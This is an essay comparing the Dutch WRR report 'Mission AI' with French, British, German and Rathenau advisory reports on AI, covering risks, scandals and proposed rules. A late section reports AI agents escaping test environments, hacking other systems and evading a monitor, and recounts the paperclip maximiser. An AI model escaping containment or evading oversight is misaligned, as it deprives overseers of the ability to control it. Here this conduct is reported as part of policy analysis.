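# The WRR's "Mission AI" compared with other national advisory reports on AI

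## The five advisers and how each describes AI

*Mission AI*, by Haroon Sheikh, Corien Prins and Erik Schrijvers, is a report from the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch cabinet and parliament and is known by its Dutch initials, WRR. The Dutch original, *Opgave AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), appeared in November of that year. An English edition followed in 2023, adapted for foreign readers but not updated. The report's main claim is that AI, like the steam engine, electricity and the internal combustion engine, is a technology that will end up everywhere and change society in ways nobody can foresee. The WRR studied the history of those earlier technologies to work out what governments should do about AI.

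Dozens of countries published national AI strategies within a few years of each other, and several governments and parliaments wanted outside advice. Four advisers make a good comparison with the WRR. Cédric Villani advised the French prime minister in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018). A committee of the British House of Lords published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Germany's Data Ethics Commission gave its opinion in October 2019. The Rathenau Instituut, another Dutch body, began a series of studies on digital technology with *Urgent Upgrade* in 2017. All five advisers were writing before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so none of them considered today's general-purpose models.

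### Who asked, and who answered

A state secretary requested the Dutch report on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018, according to *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021), the letter that accompanied the finished report to parliament. The cabinet wanted research across disciplines into the effect of AI on public values, meaning the things a society wants protected no matter who runs a service, such as privacy, equal treatment and safety. It also asked whether existing policy instruments were good enough. The report followed almost three and a half years later.

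The WRR could take that long because it has had a permanent legal basis since 1976, its members hold university chairs, and it decides for itself what its publications contain. The project team read the academic literature and policy papers, commissioned background studies, including a history of comparable technologies, and spoke to more than 170 outside experts. *Mission AI* lists these experts, whose organisations include the campaign group Privacy First, Microsoft, IBM and the Dutch tax administration. Two of them, Rinie van Est and Linda Kool, worked at the Rathenau Instituut and had co-written *Urgent Upgrade*.

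Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani six months for his work, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, had just entered parliament for the governing party. His full-time team of seven came largely from the French Digital Council, a government advisory body, and included a researcher from the computer science institute INRIA and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. They heard hundreds of experts, collected ideas from thousands of citizens through an online platform, and visited ten foreign cities, including Palo Alto and Haifa. In the French edition, Villani says the text was meant to advise the government, with action in mind.

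The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, appointed its AI committee in June 2017 to look at the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, took 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Ministers had no say in its conclusions, but the committee did depend on who chose to write in.

Germany's federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in the summer of 2018 and gave it a year. Its sixteen members came from law, ethics, computer science, data protection authorities, consumer groups and industry. The government asked it questions under three headings: algorithmic decisions, AI, and data.

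The Rathenau Instituut does technology assessment, research that informs parliament and the public about the social effects of a technology. It is a permanent, publicly funded institute with its own research staff, so it has produced a series of studies on AI rather than one overall judgement. One of these studies, *Urgent Upgrade*, originated in a motion in the Dutch senate.

These arrangements explain much about what each adviser produced. An MP who has six months to report to a prime minister writes a plan of action. A parliamentary committee weighs testimony and makes recommendations that ministers can accept or refuse, so it tends to stay close to what its witnesses said. A commission that includes both regulators and industry has to negotiate its text, and one with many lawyers will produce categories that a legislator can copy. A technology assessment institute can describe a problem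 years before anyone drafts a bill, and leave politicians to decide what to do about it.

A scientific council also has the unusual freedom to tell its client that the question was wrong. The WRR came close to doing so when the cabinet asked about AI's impact on public values. The council answered that "impact" is a misleading word and that nobody can know in advance which values AI will affect.

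### AI as a system technology

The WRR took its definition of AI from the European Commission's expert group, which describes AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, towards specific goals. The WRR preferred this to equating AI with algorithms, which would include far too much, or reserving the term for machines with every human skill, which would leave nothing to regulate.

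The classification matters more than the definition. Economists use the term "general purpose technology" for inventions that are useful almost anywhere. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept in the 1990s and gave three criteria for it. Sheikh and colleagues test AI against each of them.

A general purpose technology has to spread through many sectors, and by 2021 AI was already in factories, farms, hospitals, banks and government offices. It also has to keep improving technically, so that it gets cheaper and better. *Mission AI* cites growing computing power and a run of research milestones as evidence of this. Finally, it has to set off complementary innovations, meaning new products and ways of working that raise productivity across the economy. The evidence for this third criterion was weaker. *Mission AI* acknowledges that AI was too young to show this conclusively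 and relies on forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC, which are not neutral on the subject. *AI and the Economy* (2026) counts all three criteria as met, with complementary innovation in medicine, finance, transport and research, though it too expects the largest indirect effects to lie ahead.

The WRR established that AI is a general purpose technology but preferred to call it a "system technology". The economic literature on general purpose technologies tries to measure growth and argues about which inventions qualify (one author finds twenty-eight in it), while the WRR wanted to study changes that do not show up in growth figures. The word "system" also has two meanings here. AI is part of a system, since it needs data, chips and networks much as electricity needs generators and cables, and it affects the systems of a society, such as its courts, schools and labour market.

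Some researchers think the economists' framework suits AI badly. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects that AI can be part of almost any other technology, which makes its spread very hard to measure, and that the framework treats such technologies as if they came from outside the economy. The first objection has little bearing on the WRR, which was not measuring anything. The WRR shares the second, since it describes society and technology as shaping each other over decades, but it still uses the framework's criteria to decide which technologies belong in the class.

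### Five tasks, and what happened with the car

The WRR derived five tasks from the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer that every society faces when a technology of this kind leaves the laboratory. Each task comes with a question.

Demystification means clarifying what we are talking about. New technologies attract wild hopes and fears, and interested parties feed both. Thomas Edison, who was selling direct current, campaigned for the electric chair to run on his rival's alternating current so that people would associate alternating current with death. The myths about AI that the WRR identified in 2021 include the beliefs that AI systems are objective and that they could come to match or exceed every human ability.

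Contextualisation is about how the technology will work in practice. A car, for example, needs steel, tyres, petrol stations and above all roads, because it is not much good in open country. People adapt the surroundings until the machine works well in them, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "enveloping". Organisations have to adapt too, which is one reason electricity took years to make the economy more productive.

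Engagement concerns who should be involved. Large companies and governments usually get a new technology first, and it tends to strengthen those who were already strong. Sheikh and colleagues write that cars gradually drove market traders, horse riders and pedestrians off the road, and that in the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were for cars. Resistance can improve a technology as well as obstruct it. For example, an activist engineer in the Netherlands invented the speed hump in 1970.

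Regulation concerns what kind of framework is necessary. The difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma. Rules are easy to introduce when a technology is new, but nobody knows yet which ones are needed. By the time the need is clear, habits have formed and powerful companies have grown up around the technology, which makes rules harder to introduce.

Positioning asks how a country relates to others, both in trade and in security.

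The WRR's most frequent example is the car, which took decades to regulate. The Netherlands introduced its first urban speed limit in 1957 and motorway limits in 1974. It made seat belts compulsory in the front seats in 1975 and for other passengers in 1992, and introduced regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles in 1982. Driving tests, number plates, insurance and airbags each have their own history. The WRR concludes that governments should expect to keep legislating for decades, because nobody could have listed all the necessary measures when the first cars appeared. It also concludes that regulation helped the car spread, because people trusted driving more as it became safer.

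The second conclusion is plausible but less certain than it looks. It is inferred from the fact that rules and cars developed together, and we can't know how cars would have fared without the rules. The argument also includes a counterexample: Britain's Red Flag Acts, in the second half of the nineteenth century, required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every mechanical vehicle, which removed most of the advantage of having one. The history therefore shows that good rules and a successful technology can coexist, which is enough to answer people who say that any rule will stifle innovation.

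### How far the analogy carries

The WRR says that history does not repeat itself, and it spends several pages on how AI differs from earlier technologies. Citizens are better organised than when the steam engine was introduced, there are more international agreements, and the scientific community is much more connected. AI developers are also more scattered than those in biotechnology, which makes it harder to agree on universal standards.

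The general weaknesses of arguing from precedent have had more attention in the debate comparing AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses two that also apply to the Dutch report: one historical case proves little, and the historical record may be biased. The WRR's four main cases are better than one, but all four are technologies that succeeded. They therefore show more about how societies come to accept a technology than about when they were right to refuse one. The WRR also briefly discusses nuclear power and genetically modified crops, largely to show how public perception can decide a technology's fate. The same literature review also offers a defence that suits the WRR. A comparison can be useful even where the old policies do not transfer, because working out why they don't is informative.

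The analogy with electricity is probably weakest on autonomy. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which predates all five advisers' reports, accepts the comparison on economics but points out that intelligent systems, unlike electricity, act to some extent independently and unpredictably. The WRR also describes AI as a technology that can make other technologies act without a person in between, as when a self-driving car brakes on its own, and notes that this raises questions of control and liability. Among its five tasks, though, autonomy comes up mainly under contextualisation, as a problem of how people and machines work together. The WRR took these tasks from the history of machines that mostly did what somebody set them to do, and it is not obvious that a history of things that act by themselves would produce the same five.

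### Power, ethics, algorithms and values

Villani sees AI above all as a matter of power, because the countries that lead in it will capture much of the value of the industries they transform and will control systems that other countries depend on. Villani writes that France and Europe could already be regarded as "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term from a 2013 French senate report. The examples given are the French education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the domestic security service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

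Villani argues that market forces will not guarantee independence, so the state has to choose a few strategic sectors and reduce the large platforms' control over data. Villani wants data to become a common good, a resource whose users set the terms on which they share it. Companies would pool data with the state as a trusted intermediary, and in some cases the state could force them to open it up. "Meaningful" in the English title translates the French *sens*, which, according to the French edition, covers direction, significance and explanation.

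Under the WRR's fifth task, Mission AI finds no historical basis for the idea that one country can win a technology race and keep its advantage. Britain did most of the work on the steam engine, but an American design later came to dominate the British market. This history weakens Villani's more alarming passages about countries but supports his concern about companies. Just before the First World War, the biggest firms in the world were the electrical companies General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and AEG, and in 1903 AEG and General Electric had agreed to divide world markets between them. A country without such a firm had reason to worry, whether or not national leads lasted.

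The Lords committee also worried about the American and Chinese lead, but it was more optimistic. Although Britain could not outspend either country, the committee argued that it could lead in AI ethics because it had strong universities, respected courts and experience in regulating finance. The committee proposed five principles as the start of a code. It treated ethics as a national strength that a country could even profit from. This advantage exists only if other countries want to copy Britain's approach.

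Germany's Data Ethics Commission focused on algorithmic systems, meaning software together with its data, users and setting, and treated AI as one variety among others. A simple points formula that decides who gets a loan can do as much damage as a neural network, so the commission saw little sense in rules that covered only one of them. It made separate recommendations for data, based on who may do what with them, and for algorithmic systems, based on how much harm a system could do. The WRR rejected defining AI this broadly. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the commission wanted a workable scope for a law, while the WRR wanted a historical category.

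The Rathenau Instituut covered a wider subject still, grouping AI with robots, biometrics, digital platforms and the internet of things. *Urgent Upgrade* treats them all as technologies that put public values under pressure. It names those values and then examines whether existing laws and supervisors protect them. A year later, the Dutch cabinet asked the WRR to do much the same.

### Can anyone list the effects?

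The WRR thought a list was the wrong tool. It counted more than 300 existing sets of ethical codes and guidelines for AI, including those of the European Commission's expert group, UNESCO and the AI Now Institute. It called such work important but objected, for several reasons, to treating any list as complete.

AI will spread through all of society but has only begun to, so any list of the values it affects is provisional. It affects more than the values people usually attach to it, such as transparency and explainability. In a hospital or a classroom, it affects whatever matters there. Its effects are also hard to predict. People expected the car to make cities cleaner by getting rid of horse manure. A technology can even change the values themselves, as the car changed what people meant by freedom and privacy. The WRR sees a danger that officials will tick off the values on their list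 and believe they have AI under control.

This is a good argument against complacency but a weaker one for doing without lists, because lists give people something specific to check. An inspector reviewing a benefits agency's risk model can ask whether it treats people equally and whether the agency can explain its decisions, but she cannot easily ask whether the model has been demystified. When a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government fraud detection system, in 2020, it relied on the right to respect for private life, one of the rights listed in the then seventy-year-old European Convention on Human Rights.

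The history of the car suggests that lists cover direct harms rather well but miss slow, structural ones. That is a narrower claim than the WRR makes, so the history does not settle the matter in the WRR's favour either. Nobody in 1900 could foresee measures such as the seat belt, the airbag and the roadworthiness test, but the value behind them, road safety, was obvious from the start, since the Red Flag Acts already dealt with it. A list would have missed other things, such as air pollution and the way the car changed the layout of towns.

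In its final chapter, the WRR concedes that the five tasks are a long-term framework and do not answer what needs doing now. It therefore adds two recommendations for each task, plus a closing one on how government should organise itself. Some are easy to check, such as keeping a public register of the algorithms a government uses. Others, such as making learning about AI an explicit goal of government, are hardly more concrete than the tasks they belong to. The chapter also describes what is at stake if a government neglects each task, and under engagement alone it names equality, privacy, non-discrimination, autonomy, participation, inclusion and pluralism, so the WRR also needs a list to explain why the tasks matter. Still, the five tasks are more useful to the WRR's client, a cabinet deciding which laws to prepare over the next ten years, than to the inspector.

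## The risks each report addresses

The Rathenau Instituut's *Urgent Upgrade* is organized around seven public values that digital technology puts under pressure: privacy, autonomy, safety and security, control over technology, human dignity, justice, and the balance of power. The WRR came to distrust this kind of list. Each value covers a group of problems, with discrimination, for example, under justice, and unemployment and the loss of skills under human dignity. The institute found that existing laws and supervisors protected privacy and data security reasonably well, but the rest much less.

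The other four advisers covered many of the same risks, but with some large gaps. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) has no section on energy use, for example, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission left out autonomous weapons. For each of nine risks, the table shows whether each adviser made a recommendation about it, only mentioned it, or did not treat it as a separate subject. *Urgent Upgrade* ends with general recommendations, such as strengthening supervisors, so Rathenau's column contains only mentions and gaps.

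| Risk | WRR (2021) | Villani (2018) | Lords (2018) | Data Ethics Commission (2019) | Rathenau (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and opaque decisions | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention |
| Privacy and surveillance | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention |
| Power of large technology companies | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention |
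| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention | Mention | Mention |
| Jobs | Mention | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention | Mention |
| Energy use | Mention | Recommendation | Absent | Mention | Absent |
| Autonomous weapons | Mention | Recommendation | Recommendation | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation and "digital dictatorship" | Recommendation | Absent | Recommendation | Recommendation | Mention |
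| Loss of control over very capable AI | Mention | Mention | Mention | Absent | Absent |

### Unfair decisions and black boxes

The advisers agree most about discrimination, and "Mission AI" best explains how it gets into a system. One cause is the training data. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an algorithm for handling aircraft failed to recognise a white Delta Airlines plane because it had learned mainly from KLM's blue fleet that aircraft are blue. The same kind of error happens with people, with more serious consequences. Deleting sensitive information such as ethnicity from the data doesn't solve the problem, since a system can still infer a good deal of it from postcodes.

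Who benefits from an AI system also depends on the goal it is given. A hospital, for example, can tune its software to treat as many patients as possible or to save as much money as possible. Engineers can't settle the matter by making the software "fair", because some reasonable definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible and somebody has to choose between them. COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, overestimated the risk for black people and underestimated it for white people. Its 137 questions covered topics like debt and poor schooling, so its score partly measured poverty.

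Opacity makes such faults harder to find. The WRR points out that people use the term "black box" for very different situations. Experts may understand a system that other people don't, or a company may keep its workings secret. Tracing one result through its many interacting calculations may take enormous effort, or no human may be able to follow its logic. Governments can deal with secrecy in their contracts, but incomprehensible logic is a scientific problem. Villani wanted more research into explaining AI. The Lords committee warned that regulators might have to ban opaque systems from sensitive areas of life if companies did not make them more intelligible.

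### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked seventeen types of data from bodies such as the tax authorities and the Employee Insurance Agency, and used a risk model to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Sheikh and colleagues note that an early name for the system was "Black Box". Officials had to investigate before making any decision with legal consequences. SyRI's opponents argued that local authorities used it mainly in areas already known as problem neighbourhoods.

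A coalition of civil society groups and individuals sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. It saw a danger that SyRI would unintentionally connect poverty or a migrant background with fraud, but it did not find that this had happened. The WRR writes that the court considered SyRI in line with deep learning and self-learning systems. However, the state never disclosed the risk model, so the ruling depends on what the law allowed rather than on how the software behaved.

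The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with high scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this factor unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the model only selected people for checks. Officials then treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

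In their introduction, Sheikh and colleagues say that the tax administration's use of algorithms caused the scandal. This overstates the software's role. Their later chapter on policy is more accurate, describing the scandal as an example of what happens when nobody reflects critically on a system's output. They recommend that the officials who use a system give feedback to its developers, and that feedback also come from the people it affects. Parents whom the tax administration has wrongly accused, for example, know something about the model that its developers don't.

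Villani wrote of a high risk that algorithms would embed existing discrimination, and the Lords committee wanted to keep the prejudices of the past out of automated systems. Both were warning about possible harm, whereas the WRR wrote its 2021 advice after the Dutch government had already done harm with two systems. A court had stopped one, and a cabinet had fallen over a scandal involving the other. Rathenau had come closest to predicting this, because its 2017 study found that the Netherlands protected justice less well than privacy.

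### Two bad habits

The WRR's "Mission AI" argues that the Dutch government had two bad habits, and that the scandals had merely pushed it from one to the other. It does not conclude that the government should use less AI.

"Mission AI" addresses the risk of "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve any problem. In April 2020 the Dutch government held an "appathon" to find a coronavirus tracing app without first asking whether doctors and public health services needed one. None of the entries met the government's conditions. New Zealand simply asked people to keep a diary of their contacts.

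The other habit is a "technophobic" reflex. After SyRI and the benefits scandal, the government became hesitant about algorithms in general. In May 2021 the House of Representatives voted by a large majority to ban the government from using discriminatory algorithms, and the wording also ruled out using AI for positive discrimination. The WRR feared that such caution would deprive the country of benefits such as better medical diagnosis, lower energy consumption and cleaner air. It wanted officials to start with small projects, evaluate them quickly and have room to make mistakes.

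The warning about missed opportunities is fair, because people can also suffer when a government fails to use a good tool, even though nobody can identify them. Still, "reflex" is an unkind word for the caution that officials could be expected to show after a court ruling and a scandal of that size. The WRR doesn't estimate what the Netherlands lost through hesitation. It also allows room for mistakes only if they don't harm civic values. In welfare, where a mistake can leave a family in debt for years, that condition rules out a good deal of experimenting.

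### Surveillance, manipulation and market power

The Data Ethics Commission considered most risks in terms of self-determination, a person's freedom to run their own life. It held that human dignity rules out total digital monitoring and the humiliation of people through deception or manipulation. Its examples of indefensible uses of data include addictive designs, the targeted exploitation of people's weaknesses, and "dark patterns", which are screens laid out to trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. None of these practices requires advanced AI, and the commission thought that German law already offered many ways to stop them but that the authorities had made too little use of those powers against the largest companies.

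The WRR saw surveillance as built into the internet economy, where many companies earn their money by tracking people and AI lets them do it better. The council also worried that the state would fall behind, since the police have to follow strict rules, while private citizens might soon be able to identify suspects with their own facial recognition software. "Mission AI" also described surveillance at work. An app at the Dutch postal company PostNL calculated how long a delivery round should take, with little allowance for the weather, and workers who took longer could expect to be disciplined.

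All five advisers were uneasy about the large technology companies. The Lords committee concentrated on data monopolies. It feared that a few firms held so much data that smaller companies and universities could not compete, and it called on the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review the matter proactively. This focus has dated a little, because a lack of chips and computing power now holds newcomers back at least as much as a lack of data. "Mission AI" took a wider view, noting that a very small number of providers dominated the supply of certain crucial components to Dutch higher education and that network effects help such firms move into other sectors.

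Dependence on foreign suppliers is the main theme of the Villani report. The WRR saw the issue differently and pointed to the Dutch chip companies ASML and NXP, which were already caught up in trade disputes between the United States and China. The Data Ethics Commission made the digital sovereignty of Germany and Europe one of its guiding aims and objected to vendor lock-in, where a customer can't afford to switch suppliers.

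The WRR went further than the other reports on the risks from authoritarian states. It used the term "digital dictatorship" for the use of digital technology to control a population, a practice that China and Russia were also exporting. The Chinese version is expensive and allows almost total control of the internet. Russia relies more on intimidation, legislation and equipment that copies internet traffic for the secret services, an approach that may suit poorer regimes better. The WRR wanted the Netherlands to stop importing such technology and selling Dutch technology to governments that would use it to control their populations.

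It also called for the country to prepare for an "information war" involving deepfakes and messages tailored to individuals. The Lords committee's report, published three years earlier, opens with an imagined ordinary day in the near future. A member of parliament has to defend herself against a video that seems to show her attacking her party leader, while experts argue over whether it is real. The committee recommended urgent research into how AI could mislead public opinion.

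### Jobs, energy and weapons

Villani took AI's effects on work more seriously than the other advisers did. He proposed a public lab to anticipate how automation would change occupations and to test ways of helping people through the change, beginning with those most at risk. He thought working alongside machines could be alienating or liberating, depending on how employers arranged it. The Lords committee expected many jobs to disappear, many to improve and many new ones to appear, and it wanted large investments in retraining.

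The WRR was less worried about mass redundancy. It wrote that the expectation appeared unfounded, and that the same fear about earlier system technologies had proved a complete myth. Relying on that history is risky. The steam engine and electricity replaced particular kinds of labour, and displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. Whether that remains possible depends on how much AI can do, which can't be inferred from the past. A lab that continuously monitors the effects on work, like Villani's, is useful whichever forecast is right.

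Energy received the least attention overall, and Villani was again the exception. He devoted one of his six parts to ecology and wrote that the AI industry had to make it the first priority. AI could help save energy and improve recycling, but the systems themselves also had to use as little energy and as few resources as possible. He also wanted the state to release ecological data. The WRR remarks that AI's ecological footprint gets little attention, but discusses it only briefly itself. Villani's treatment of ecology is among the parts of the French report that have aged best, because data centres now use so much more electricity.

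The Lords committee objected to the British government's definition of an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. Hardly any weapon would meet that standard, so a government could oppose autonomous weapons while buying machines that other countries would call autonomous. The committee asked for a new definition within eight months, closer to those used elsewhere, but the Ministry of Defence declined. Villani suggested an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons. The WRR welcomed international efforts to control them but argued that the debate about security had become too narrow, and made its own recommendation about the information war instead.

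### What they said about superhuman AI

Villani called the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, a "myth". He saw it as one of several stories that prominent figures in the industry were promoting, and he linked it to California's strong influence on how people think about technology. In his part on ethics, he discussed the algorithms already present in daily life rather than speculating about existential threats.

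The Lords committee discussed the prospect of superintelligent machines but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Data Ethics Commission took no position on such machines beyond its general principle that technology should serve people. Rathenau's "control over technology" was about opaque or unpredictable algorithms, not machines more capable than their makers.

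*Mission AI* has the longest discussion, which covers two separate myths. One is that AI will soon equal humans. Sheikh and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, as "still far beyond our reach". In their view, people attribute human qualities to machines, mistake success at simple problems for progress on hard ones, and overlook how badly systems perform outside controlled conditions. They expected more systems that beat humans at particular tasks, but thought AGI would need further fundamental breakthroughs.

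But the WRR also criticised people who dismissed concerns about superhuman AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, objected that nobody was busy colonising Mars, whereas companies were investing heavily in AGI. The WRR agreed with Russell and said the goal of AGI deserved to be taken very seriously.

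The other myth is that malign AI could turn against people. The WRR argued that machines have no reason to develop a lust for power or a fear of death, because being intelligent is different from wanting something. It did see a danger in AI that pursues a flawed goal too well. It cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is told to make as many paper clips as possible and wipes out humanity so that it can carry on undisturbed. A more familiar example is social media software that selects posts to attract more clicks. According to Russell, such software learned to make users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

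"Mission AI" rejects the film image of malicious AI but accepts the underlying worry about losing control of AI, since the machine in its paper clip example kills everyone without malice. The chapter summary nonetheless lists this worry as a myth, and none of the report's eleven recommendations deals with an AI system that people can no longer control.

### How the dismissals look in 2026

The forecast about capabilities has aged badly. *Mission AI* opens with GPT-3, the language model *The Guardian* used to produce an article in 2020, and treats it as an example of hype because human editors had assembled the article from eight attempts. Much of the progress since then has come from enlarging and refining that kind of model. The same general-purpose systems now write software, conduct research and prove theorems. People still argue about whether such systems count as AGI, but it is much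 harder to maintain that they are narrow.

The WRR's argument about malice has held up better. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. The UK AI Security Institute found that year that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated environments, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. Neither case requires malice from the AI. But the WRR had also reassured readers that malign AI presupposes AGI, and that AGI was a very distant prospect. Systems have since become difficult to contain, although there is no agreement that AGI has arrived.

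The main argument that the advisers made a mistake rests on the WRR's own point that rules are easier to introduce while a technology is young. If so, the fact that the most serious risk was "far off" was a reason to start work on it early, or at least to ask somebody to monitor it, which would have taken little effort. The Lords committee also treated superintelligence and mundane risks as alternatives, although a government can prepare for both.

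There is also a good case for working on present harms. A fairly simple model contributed to serious harm to thousands of Dutch parents, at a time when nobody could have said what a law on superhuman AI should contain. Such work also applies to newer systems. The WRR warned that putting a human in charge of a system achieves little if that person has no time to intervene, or has stopped questioning a machine that is usually right. It had self-driving cars and police software in mind, but anyone who supervises AI agents today faces the same problem.

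In 2018 or 2021, an adviser could reasonably spend most of a report on discrimination and surveillance. It was harder to defend telling a government that very capable AI was too remote to plan for, because the evidence left that uncertain.

### What the advisers said next

Most of these institutions returned to the subject of AI after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2023, the Rathenau Instituut published a study of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The institute applied its 2017 method to this more powerful technology. It found that generative AI magnifies familiar risks, such as discrimination and disinformation, and adds new ones, for instance to creative work. It also doubted whether existing and planned policy would be enough.

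In France, a new AI Commission reported to the government in March 2024. It expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic economic growth, and it warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism. Its greatest fear was that France would fall behind, which had been Villani's fear too.

The House of Lords came closest to revising its position. Its Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), still thought that concern about existential risk was distracting the government from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and the dominance of a few companies. But it did not rule out catastrophe, and it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Unlike the reports of 2017 to 2021, it also gave time frames for its scepticism, judging it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years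 and highly likely that they would not do so within ten.

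## The legal rules each report proposes

The reports would apply different rules to a benefits agency that buys software to give every claimant a fraud score and investigates the highest scores first. Germany's Data Ethics Commission would put the software in a class that carries legal duties. The Villani report would have it audited, the House of Lords committee would give the agency a code of conduct, and the Rathenau Instituut would give claimants new rights. The WRR would require the agency to register the system and train its staff, but its main legal proposal was a plan for making laws.

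### Germany's five levels

The German commission measures a system's "criticality", which combines how likely the system is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly a mistake could hurt one person, how many people it could reach, and how it would affect society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on whether an official only consults the software's calculation, has little real choice but to follow it, or plays no part in the decision. It also depends on how complex the decision is and whether anyone can undo its effects. The same software can be more critical when the state or a company that dominates its market runs it.

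| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality requirements that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after the event |
| 3 | Regular or significant | The same, plus possible approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Stricter duties, such as publishing the factors in a calculation and their weights, and possibly a live connection for supervisors |
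| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The commission considered almost any use of algorithms by public authorities particularly sensitive. Fraud scoring can deprive many poor households of their income, so it probably belongs at level 3 or 4. But the commission left the detailed criteria to legislators, including where "significant" harm ends and "serious" harm begins. That boundary matters a great deal to an agency using such scores, because at level 4 it might have to publish its weightings, which the Dutch state refused to do with SyRI. The agency would no doubt object that fraudsters would then learn to avoid a high score.

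The Data Ethics Commission wanted the European Union to put these rules into one regulation on algorithmic systems, with further laws for particular sectors. It thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was not enough on its own. A system can harm people without using any data about them, and the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions give little protection when an official decides someone's case by following the system's recommendation.

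The commission rejected making software a legal person that could owe damages. It said a bank that uses an autonomous system to check customers' creditworthiness should be at least as liable as if an employee had done the checking. It also wanted consumer associations to be able to sue without waiting for a regulator to act or a victim to authorise them.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warned of overregulation. The complaint has some force, since "algorithmic system" covers nearly all software, and even a harmless program has to be assessed before it can be put in level 1. Approval procedures also burden small developers more than large ones. The consumer federation vzbv supported the scheme, which its director, Klaus Müller, had helped to write. The argument for protecting consumers is that they can hardly protect themselves when they rarely know a score exists, let alone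 why theirs is bad. Industry also had a say in the text through Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries, who sat on the commission. The commission itself warned that overly rigid laws could stifle progress.

### Villani's audits

Villani proposed fewer rules but gave more thought to how to prove that an algorithm discriminates. Because an outsider's observations often don't count as evidence in court, Villani wanted certified public experts who could examine algorithms and databases for judges and regulators.

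These auditors could sometimes test a system without reading its source code. On a recruitment website, they could submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries the site offers. The law could force the company to open an interface for such tests. An auditor could test the benefits agency the same way, using invented pairs of claimants who differ only in nationality. Such a test would probably have exposed the bias in the Dutch childcare benefits model quickly, but it would not have shown what officials did to the parents the model picked out.

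Villani also wanted developers to carry out a discrimination impact assessment, as a companion to the privacy assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky data processing. Free software would help less experienced developers do this. Because developers would be assessing their own work, the assessment would be much more useful combined with the audits.

The last part of the scheme was collective redress. In France, associations could bring a group action over misuse of personal data, but the court could only order the misuse to stop. Villani wanted victims to receive compensation as well. France allowed this in June 2018, three months after the report, but the bill had been before parliament since December 2017, so the report was at most partly responsible. Group actions would still leave a gap, because data protection law covers identifiable people, whereas an algorithm that sends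 more police patrols to a district affects everyone who lives there.

### The Lords' code

Some witnesses told the Lords committee they wanted immediate regulation, but few could say which rules they had in mind. Others warned that if a law applied only to "AI", companies would stop using the word. The committee concluded that a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own sectors needed.

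It suggested five principles instead:

- AI should be developed for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- It should not diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

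The committee wanted a cross-sector "AI code" for companies and public bodies, which could later become the basis for legislation. The principle of intelligibility was the strictest. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. That standard would be demanding for our benefits agency, but a claimant could not enforce it because the code would be voluntary.

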